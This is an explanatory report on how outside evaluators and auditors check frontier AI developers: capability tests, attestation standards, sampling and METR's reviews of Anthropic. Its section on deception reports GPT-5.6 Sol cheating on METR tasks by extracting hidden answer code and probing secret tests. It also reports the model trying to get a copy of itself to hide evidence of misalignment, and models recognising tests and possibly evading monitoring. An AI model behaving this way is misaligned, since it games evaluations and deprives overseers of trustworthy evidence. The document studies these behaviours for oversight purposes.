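Readers should also check the date of an evaluation and the version of the model tested. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then it had finished another assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view. The snapshot it had tested appears there as "Model 3 Early".

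### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Because testers can't let someone make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory protocols, and infer the real risk from the answers. The Frontier Model Forum explains that this inference can fail because a model may know a lot of microbiology without being able to help with the step that stops most people. Reviewers should therefore check that the questions are about that step and are hard enough.

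Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model, gives an example of an evaluation result. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2 covers those relevant to making new ones. Anthropic ran a range of tests. It treats the model as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it hasn't reached CB-2. It found only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how well the model can stand in for scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for two other models.

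This is a developer's judgement of its own model, and it appears in the card's summary as a category with no score. Anthropic could test any version for as long as it liked, which outside evaluators rarely can. But nobody outside the company chose the tests or decided which weaknesses were disqualifying. A specialist evaluator such as SecureBio could rerun the tests closest to the CB-2 threshold or try different ones. The Forum considers replication most useful for results near a threshold, but says replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original tests, which are often hard to get.

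### Testing for a tendency to deceive

A model's abilities and tendencies need different tests. A model that can write a convincing lie may rarely do so, and testers who want to know how often it lies have to give it opportunities to lie and watch what it does. The Forum describes Apollo Research's techniques as aimed at "scheming", which roughly means a model pursuing its own goals while hiding them.

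METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, but its evaluation produced evidence about deception. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to score it.

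The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Its usual practice of counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

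OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour and so would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But a company can catch clumsy deception and still miss skilful deception. METR partly accepts this objection, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It also warns that the cheating rate can depend on the wording of tasks and prompts.

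### How a test goes wrong, and how that shows

A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. If Heron breaks into a practice network and reviewers confirm that it didn't cheat, it is capable of breaking into that network. If it fails, the reason may be that the testers gave it poor tools or stopped too early. Someone relying on a finding of low ability should therefore look closely at how hard the testers tried.

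Evaluators who are short of time tend to run fewer tasks. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. A full time-horizon measurement can take up an entire ten-day access period, leaving no time to follow up on unexpected results.

Weak effort to draw out a model's abilities is harder to detect from a published summary. The best evidence is in the records of individual runs, which show whether the model refused, lost access to a tool or ran out of tokens. A large jump in the score after a change of scaffold is another warning sign. If a report doesn't describe the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token limit, its readers should treat the score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

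Tasks also stop being useful when models become too good at them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit. METR had to rely on background trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The same problem shows up statistically as an interval that stretches far upwards, like the one that reaches 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that a nearly saturated test makes it very hard to tell strong models apart.

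Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers can't rely on the chain of thought to detect this. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model is just getting better at evading monitoring.

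Experts disagree about what to do instead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample how models behave when nothing suggests they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. METR says that checking for evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

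## How an auditor attests that a company followed its safety framework

An auditor who checks Larkfield's compliance works mostly from records that existed before she arrived. Suppose the company asks her in January 2029 to report on the calendar year 2028, in which it released 12 models, including Heron on 1 June. She decides whether she can take the job, determines exactly what Larkfield had to do, gets its managers to state in writing that they did it, gathers evidence and signs an opinion. Professional standards govern each step, though their drafters did not have AI companies in mind.

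### Choosing the standard

American accountants follow attestation standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that Section 105 applies to every attestation, a section from the 200 series adds rules for the level of service, and a section from the 300 series may add rules for a particular subject.

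Section 315 of the attestation standards covers compliance with laws, regulations, rules, contracts or grants, according to *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*, a chapter of a Wiley guide for practitioners. That list doesn't include a company's own policy, but an audit under the Illinois law probably still falls under section 315 because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks. If Larkfield volunteered for the same check when no law required it, the auditor might have to rely on the general sections alone.

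To get an opinion under section 315, Larkfield's managers must first measure the company's compliance and give the auditor a written statement about it. The general sections allow a "direct examination", in which the company doesn't have to do either and only has to acknowledge that it is responsible (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). But this option isn't available for any subject that has its own section in the 300 series (Journal of Accountancy).

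The AICPA proposed a broad revision of these standards in early 2026. If adopted, the revision will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, too late for Larkfield's 2028 audit. The PCAOB's compliance standard is an older AICPA text that describes much the same steps as ISAE 3000, the international standard.

### Accepting the job

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may take the job only if she has no reason to doubt her independence, her team together has the necessary skills, and she expects to get the evidence she needs. If Larkfield's draft contract kept the test logs from her, and she thought she couldn't reach a conclusion without them, she would have to turn the job down unless a law required her to take it.

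She should also settle practical matters now, while she can still decline the job. The standard requires her to keep a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what she did, what she found and how she reached her main judgements. A contract that stops her from taking notes while at Larkfield's premises could make that impossible. She might agree to leave the sensitive material in a locked room at Larkfield if she can write down which records she inspected and when.

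### Turning promises into criteria

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. The standard rules out "vague descriptions of expectations". It also requires the criteria to be available to the people who will use the report, so Larkfield can't have the auditor measure it against an internal document that those readers can't see.

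The table below lists three promises that Larkfield's framework might contain, how each could become a criterion, and what the auditor would ask for.

| Promise in the framework | Testable criterion | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We test every new model for cyberattack ability before release." | Larkfield ran its full hacking test on the same version it released, and recorded the score, before any customer had access. | Dated test log; digital fingerprints of the tested and released files; time of the first customer request |
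| "The chief risk officer approves each release." | The officer approved the release in writing, after receiving the test score and before any customer had access. | Approval with a time set by the system; the message that delivered the score; interview with the officer |
| "We keep adequate security around unreleased model weights." | The security lead approved each grant of access to the weights before the access began. | Approval tickets; access logs; staff lists |

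Even the first promise leaves open whether a version of Heron that Larkfield fine-tunes in August and offers to customers is a new model. The PCAOB standard lets an auditor add a paragraph to her report describing how management interpreted a requirement and where the interpretation came from. A reader who thinks the August version should have counted can then see that Larkfield left it out.

The third promise needs much more work because of the word "adequate". The PCAOB standard gives a similar example from finance. A rule to "maintain $25,000 in capital" contains its own criterion, but an auditor who reports on a rule to "maintain adequate capital" has to state what she took "adequate" to mean. Larkfield should write the more precise promise itself, because an auditor who drafted it would later be judging her own work.

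The criterion in the table covers only who may open the files, so a company could meet it even if an outside hacker stole them. Many readers would expect "adequate security" to cover such theft. Under ISAE 3000, criteria written for one particular job are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, so Larkfield would need further criteria for break-ins, or the report would have to state plainly that it covers only staff access.

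*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to make a framework checkable. In one, a reviewer grades each promise as written, which is cheap and easy to follow but leaves a lot to opinion. In another, the company first lists its controls (the policies, processes and technical measures that carry out each promise), and the reviewer marks each one as implemented or not. The paper gives a hypothetical example of five controls for keeping a safety case (a company's structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. They include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release.

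The other possibility is a maturity scale, which rates a process from "reactive" to "optimized". The company passes if it reaches a target level. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, since someone has to define several levels when only one decides whether the company complied.

### Promises too vague to check

Many promises in real frameworks, like Larkfield's third, use words such as "adequate" or "low risk". Homewood and colleagues quote OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and a 2025 Anthropic framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic could not break that commitment, because "may" makes it optional. Homewood and colleagues warn that checking such commitments can become a box-ticking exercise, and they suggest replacing optional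 clauses with if-then commitments. Anthropic could, for instance, name the conditions under which it must consult an outside expert.

Asking for a lower level of assurance doesn't solve this, because under ISAE 3000 a subject that can't support reasonable assurance can't support limited assurance either. Limited assurance reduces the auditor's work, but the difficulty is in what she has to measure, which stays the same.

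Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for much auditing. She considers it valuable for outsiders to verify commitments and audit compliance, but worries that current talk of doing so puts "the cart before the horse". Her argument is about the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to know whether training only taught it to do well on those benchmarks. She writes that companies' claims about this risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

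Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend their effort on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge which investigators are good. In an attestation, by contrast, the auditor sees the evidence and her readers get her opinion and a summary of her work.

Her argument is very hard to answer where a company makes promises about risk in its framework. If Larkfield had promised that Heron would pose a "low risk" of escaping human control, two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether it had kept its word, and neither should sign an opinion on it. But many promises are about procedure. An auditor can find out today whether Larkfield ran the hacking test before 1 June by checking the date in a log, which doesn't depend on the science of loss of control. Under ISAE 3000, when only some parts of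 a subject have suitable criteria, an auditor can attest to those parts, though the report may need to explain that it doesn't cover the whole.

This reply is incomplete, because a company that knows auditors will check procedures could fill its framework with easy ones, and a long list of kept promises may lead readers to think better of the company's safety than they should. ISAE 3000 gives the auditor some protection by requiring her to consider what the client wants to leave out, and why, before accepting the engagement. But she can't make Larkfield promise anything more demanding.

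### Management's statement

Once the criteria are fixed, Larkfield's managers assert in writing that the company met them in 2028. Under the PCAOB standard, they can't base this statement only on the auditor's work, so Larkfield has to check its own compliance first. If an employee going through the 12 releases in December finds one without an approval during this check, Larkfield can tell the auditor before she finds it.

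If a law requires the audit, managers can't avoid it by refusing to make the statement. The auditor continues and disclaims an opinion (reports that she can't give one), unless she has found enough evidence to report that the company did not comply.

At the end of the job she also asks the managers for a representation letter confirming that they have told her about all the noncompliance they know of, given her all the relevant documents, passed on any messages from regulators about possible violations, and explained how they interpret any ambiguous requirements. The letter is weak evidence that Larkfield complied, since a dishonest manager would sign it too, but it makes it hard for a manager to say later that nobody asked. If the managers refuse to sign, she can't give a clean opinion.

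### How sure the auditor has to be

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels. The Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2022), an affiliate of the AICPA, describes it as "high but not absolute" and equates it with the level an auditor reaches on a company's financial statements. According to the PCAOB standard, absolute assurance is impossible because auditors use samples and judgement, controls have limits, and people who conspire to hide a violation may well succeed. So a violation discovered after a clean report doesn't prove that the auditor did her job badly.

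For limited assurance, ISAE 3000 lets the auditor examine fewer items and rely more on asking staff questions. At Larkfield, she might read the release policy, interview the chief risk officer and look at three approvals instead of 12. If an approval looked wrong, she would have to investigate until she could tell whether the problem was material, meaning important enough to matter to readers. Her report would have to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than at the reasonable level. Readers comparing two developers' clean reports can use that statement to tell whether either gives only limited assurance.

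*AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation* lists only two services under the American compliance section. One is an examination, which gives reasonable assurance. The other is agreed-upon procedures, in which the users of the report choose the steps, and the auditor carries them out and reports her findings without giving an opinion. A regulator who couldn't get Larkfield to define "adequate security" might still learn a lot this way, for example by asking an auditor to list everyone who had access to Heron's weights on 1 May.

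### Planning by risk and materiality

For an examination, the auditor plans her work around three risks set out in the PCAOB standard. Inherent risk is the risk that Larkfield would break a requirement if it had no controls. Control risk is the risk that its controls would fail to prevent or catch the violation in time, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor would miss it as well. Auditors often treat these as probabilities and multiply them:

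overall risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose she will accept an overall risk of 5 percent. She puts the inherent risk at 50 percent, because the testing rule is new and Larkfield's engineers work to tight release dates. If she puts control risk at 20 percent, she can accept a detection risk of 50 percent, since 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the controls are useless, control risk is 100 percent and detection risk has to fall to 10 percent, so she needs much more evidence of her own. The inputs are judgements, and the formula is more a way of thinking about them than a measurement. But it shows why an auditor spends time on controls even though she has to report only on whether the company complied.

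Materiality is harder to judge here than in a financial audit, where the auditor can often set a monetary threshold. Under the PCAOB standard, she considers the nature of the requirement, how often the company broke it, and what the report's readers need and expect. Releasing an untested flagship model even once would matter a great deal, whereas an approval that the officer signed on the wrong form is unlikely to matter to anyone.

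### Controls designed well and controls that operated

Say Larkfield's release software is supposed to block any model that lacks the chief risk officer's approval. To assess the control's design, the auditor asks whether it would stop an unapproved release if it worked as described. She can answer this by reading the documentation, talking to the engineers and watching one release go through. If she finds that the software accepts approval from anyone in the officer's department, the control is badly designed, even if it ran without fault all year.

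She also has to find out whether the control operated throughout 2028. For example, engineers might have used an emergency override twice in August. She wouldn't learn that by watching a release in January 2029, but she would find it in the override log. For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires her to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that the company put them in place. Asking the staff in charge isn't enough to confirm this. She must also test whether a control operated effectively if she wants to rely on it or can't get enough evidence any other way.

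A company can comply with its framework without having working controls. Larkfield might have obtained all 12 approvals only because one careful employee remembered every time. An auditor would then give a clean opinion on its compliance but not on its internal controls, and the opinion on controls would better indicate whether Larkfield would keep complying after that employee left. Anyone commissioning a report should therefore specify whether it has to cover compliance, controls or both.

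### Gathering the evidence

The auditor first checks that Larkfield's list of 12 releases is complete. She could not find a missing model by working from the list itself, so she looks for models in other records, such as customer bills, public announcements and the logs of the servers that run the models, and checks that each one is on the list.

Next she inspects the records for each release. For Heron, the test log should show that testing finished before the first customer request. She also compares the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file, so matching fingerprints show that Larkfield tested the version it sold.

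She can produce some evidence herself. For example, she could rerun Larkfield's scoring program on the saved transcripts of Heron's hacking attempts and check whether the score matches the one the officer saw. Accountants call this re-performance. It would catch a score that somebody had mistyped or altered to look better. It wouldn't show that the test was any good, and if a criterion depended on that, she would need an expert. ISAE 3000 lets her use one after she has assessed the expert's competence and objectivity, but she alone remains responsible for the conclusion.

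Interviews help an auditor find practices that nobody wrote down, such as a habit of asking for approval by telephone and filling in the form later. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or have a financial stake in a release. They suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting channels and clear instructions from management about what staff may tell a reviewer. Even if five engineers say that nobody skipped a test, an auditor would still want to check the logs.

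Under the PCAOB standard, when a regulator is involved, she should also read its reports and letters about Larkfield and, where appropriate, ask the regulator about any examination in progress. She keeps looking for evidence after the year ends. If an internal review in February 2029 finds that someone backdated an approval in 2028, that finding bears on her opinion.

### How many items to test

Larkfield released only 12 models in 2028, but suppose it granted staff access to unreleased weights 2,400 times. The auditor might check a random sample of those grants. If 5 percent of all grants lacked prior approval, each one she picked would have a 95 percent chance of being fine, and the chance that 59 in a row were fine would be:

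0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485

That is just under 5 percent, so if she tests 59 grants and finds no deviation, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the deviation rate is below 5 percent. With 58 grants the chance would be 5.1 percent, which is slightly too high.

If she wants to allow for one deviation, she needs a sample of n grants in which finding none or one would be equally surprising at a true rate of 5 percent:

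0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 93. She should choose the sample size before she starts. If she plans on 59, finds one deviation, and then tests another 34 hoping to find no more, she gives Larkfield two chances to pass. If 5 percent of grants really lacked approval, Larkfield would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5.

A larger sample supports a stronger claim. An AICPA table reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* shows that, at 95 percent confidence, finding no deviations in 150 items puts the deviation rate at no more than 2 percent, and finding none in 300 puts it at no more than 1 percent. Guidance for auditors from the US housing department, HUD (2011), accepts confidence levels of 90, 95 or 99 percent and tolerable deviation rates of 5 to 10 percent. It gives a sample size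 of only 23 for the least demanding combination. PCAOB's *AS 2315* also allows nonstatistical samples. A report that says only that the auditor "tested a sample" could therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, has auditors count an item as a deviation if they can't test it as planned or by a suitable alternative, for example because a ticket has disappeared. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing the worst records.

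A clean sample of 59 also gives less assurance than "95 percent confidence" suggests. Five percent of 2,400 is 120, so dozens of people could still have had unapproved access to the weights, and one person would be enough to steal them. If Larkfield keeps its approvals and access logs electronically, the auditor would do better to have a program compare the times for all 2,400 grants and then investigate every mismatch.

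Sampling makes even less sense for the 12 releases. The formula assumes a large population, and the sample size it gives, 59, is more releases than Larkfield has. If one of the 12 went out untested and the auditor picked six at random, she would have a 50 percent chance of missing it. Even if she picked 11, she would have an 8.3 percent chance of missing it, which is too high for 95 percent confidence, so she has to examine all 12. She would probably want to anyway, because a failure rate means little when a single untested release could be the most important fact about the year.

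### Judging deviations and signing

Suppose the auditor finds that Larkfield finished Heron's hacking test on 3 June, two days after the release, but did everything else properly. She reports this as a deviation regardless of the score, because the criterion concerned timing. She then decides how serious the deviation is and issues one of the four opinions available under the standards.

- **Unmodified.** Larkfield "complied, in all material respects", in the PCAOB standard's words. She could sign this if she had found only trivial deviations, such as an approval on an outdated form. "Unmodified" doesn't mean spotless.
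- **Qualified.** Larkfield complied "except for" a material problem that she describes. This would fit if Heron's late test was an isolated failure.
- **Adverse.** Larkfield did not comply. She would sign this if the problem was both material and pervasive, for example if five of the 12 models had gone out without approval.
- **Disclaimer.** She gives no opinion, because she couldn't get enough evidence and the gap might hide something both material and pervasive. This would fit if Larkfield had deleted its test logs for the first half of the year. If only one model's log was missing, a qualified opinion might do.

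Two careful auditors could disagree about whether Heron calls for a qualified or an adverse opinion. Under ISAE 3000, a problem confined to one part of the subject can still be pervasive if that part makes up a substantial proportion of the whole. Heron is one model out of 12, but it might account for most of Larkfield's customers and nearly all of the cyber risk. A reader should therefore look at the deviation the auditor describes as well as the type of opinion.

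For limited assurance, the auditor writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest material noncompliance, which is weaker than an opinion that Larkfield complied.

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who finds material noncompliance should give her opinion on the compliance itself, rather than on management's statement about it. Otherwise, if Larkfield's managers admitted that they tested Heron late, she could truthfully report that their statement was fair, and a hurried reader might mistake her report for a pass.

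### What a review costs, and how much of one to buy

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A paper published that month by Homewood and colleagues describes three benefits of such voluntary reviews. Staff are more likely to follow a framework if they know someone will check. Customers, governments and rival developers get a better reason to believe that the company follows it. Rivals may care because some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. The company's board also learns things that managers may not have known or passed on.

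The evidence for these benefits comes from other settings. For example, research has shown that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This evidence makes the benefits plausible for AI companies but doesn't show how large they would be.

A review requires fees for the reviewers and time from managers, engineers and lawyers, and it creates a risk of leaks. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though this is not a count of incidents caused by reviewers. Companies can lower the risk with reading rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and access limited to what each reviewer needs. A review can also reach the wrong conclusion. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers may be lenient because they want to keep large clients, and that wrongly passing a company would give both it and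 the public a false sense of security.

They then sketch three sizes of review, which companies can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, system logs and model tests |
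| Measured against | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delays | Delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

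Homewood and colleagues think both the minimalist and more ambitious designs are feasible for a leading developer's first review, but the minimalist one would be a poor basis for an attestation. Board minutes might show that Larkfield's directors discussed Heron's hacking test, but not that anyone ran it on the right version before 1 June. An auditor limited to such sources should expect to disclaim an opinion, which is a reason to refuse the job under ISAE 3000. A company that chooses when it is reviewed can also wait for a year in which it followed its framework.

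The more ambitious design comes closer, since approval emails count as process documents. But Homewood and colleagues class test results and system logs as technical sources, which only the comprehensive design includes in full. Larkfield's auditor needs both the results and the logs to check the first promise in the company's framework. She doesn't need the rest of the comprehensive design, such as testing the models herself, unless one of the criteria depends on it.

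## What each report can prove, and the reviews that fall between

Suppose an evaluator tests Heron's hacking ability after release without seeing any of Larkfield's records, while an auditor examines whether Larkfield ran its own hacking test and got the officer's approval in time. Heron counts as unsafe in this example if it can break into well-defended company networks. Larkfield either followed its framework or didn't, and Heron is either safe or unsafe, so there are four possible outcomes.

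| What happened | The evaluator reports | The auditor reports | Who misses what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework followed, Heron safe | Heron failed nearly every task | Larkfield complied | Nothing to miss on hacking or the two promises |
| Framework followed, Heron unsafe | Heron broke into most of the practice networks | Larkfield complied | The auditor misses the danger |
| Framework broken, Heron safe | Heron failed nearly every task | Larkfield released Heron before testing it | The evaluator misses the broken promise |
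| Framework broken, Heron unsafe | Heron broke into most of the practice networks | Larkfield released Heron before testing it | Each finds one failure and misses the other |

Both reports are good, but they prove less than they seem to. The evaluator may have given Heron poor tools, and she didn't check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor's opinion covers only whether Larkfield kept two promises during 2028, and Larkfield could have stopped keeping both in January 2029.

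When Larkfield followed the framework and Heron is unsafe, finding the cause requires both reports. The evaluator knows that Heron is dangerous but can't tell whether Larkfield ignored its rules or had bad ones. The auditor's clean opinion shows that Larkfield followed the two rules she checked, so it needs a better framework, such as one that bars any release above a certain hacking score. An auditor might notice the missing limit and recommend one, but she would still have to report that Larkfield complied.

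If Larkfield broke the framework but Heron is safe, the evaluator's result may reassure people who should be worried, because engineers who skipped the test for a weak model could skip it again for a strong one.

The worst outcome is also the one each assessor is most likely to misread. Suppose Larkfield never ran the hacking test. The auditor finds no score in the records, so she can report the missing test but not how much it mattered. The evaluator sees Heron break into many networks and may assume that Larkfield knew and released Heron anyway. Larkfield has to restrict Heron and repair its release process, but neither report alone would lead it to do both.

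### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

In these examples, the evaluator saw only the version of Heron that customers got. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such testing leaves out the harm a model can do inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. It also leaves out the company's procedures, which affect risk, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently.

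Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless. An auditor might also have missed the problem, since she would have looked for it only if OpenAI had promised something about how it ran models internally.

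In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In the September pledge, which Gyges quotes, Amodei wanted these evaluators to check compliance and alignment, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He called embedded assessment the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development. He compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not other companies followed.

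The compliance part of this work would still need criteria, a complete set of records and a signed conclusion to count as an attestation, and an employee's laptop contains only some of the records.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It also named SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Calling Accenture an evaluator leaves open whether it will test models or examine the company's conduct, so readers would need to check the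 stated scope of any future Accenture report.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a short Ukrainian summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives further terms. METR's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether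 it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These are much better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. A week after the announcement, though, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Gyges had already argued in September that it wouldn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The comparison with banks is weakest on this last point, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator and the regulator can order it to change. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could publish the finding, subject to redactions, but it couldn't stop a release.

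Publication can still matter a good deal, since regulators, customers and journalists can act on what they read. It matters less the more evidence is redacted.

### METR's terms for disclosing redactions

METR described its approach to risk assessment in October 2026. It wants the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This approach does not provide assurance that a company complied with its own framework. METR had expressly excluded such assurance from its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and none of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports gives an opinion on compliance.

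Cotra wants investigators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views, and she points to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the result about as well as she can. She also thinks publication helps rival developers, who learn about each other's methods mostly from public documents because they can rarely share safety information privately, for legal and social reasons.

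METR came close to this standard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

### METR's reports of 5 November

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could improve faster than anyone can check them.

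Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw employee surveys and performance data on unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

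METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

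Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

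In the other report, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and had a private version of that document. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

That threshold appears to be the one for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety framework. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

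- the company observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research;
- the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't read the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

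METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

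### Which findings concern capability, reasoning or compliance

The table sorts the main findings of both November reports.

| METR's finding | What it concerns | Is it a compliance opinion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Capability, measured across a series of models | No |
| AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration | Capability: what the models contribute to research | No |
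| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | A forecast about capability | No |
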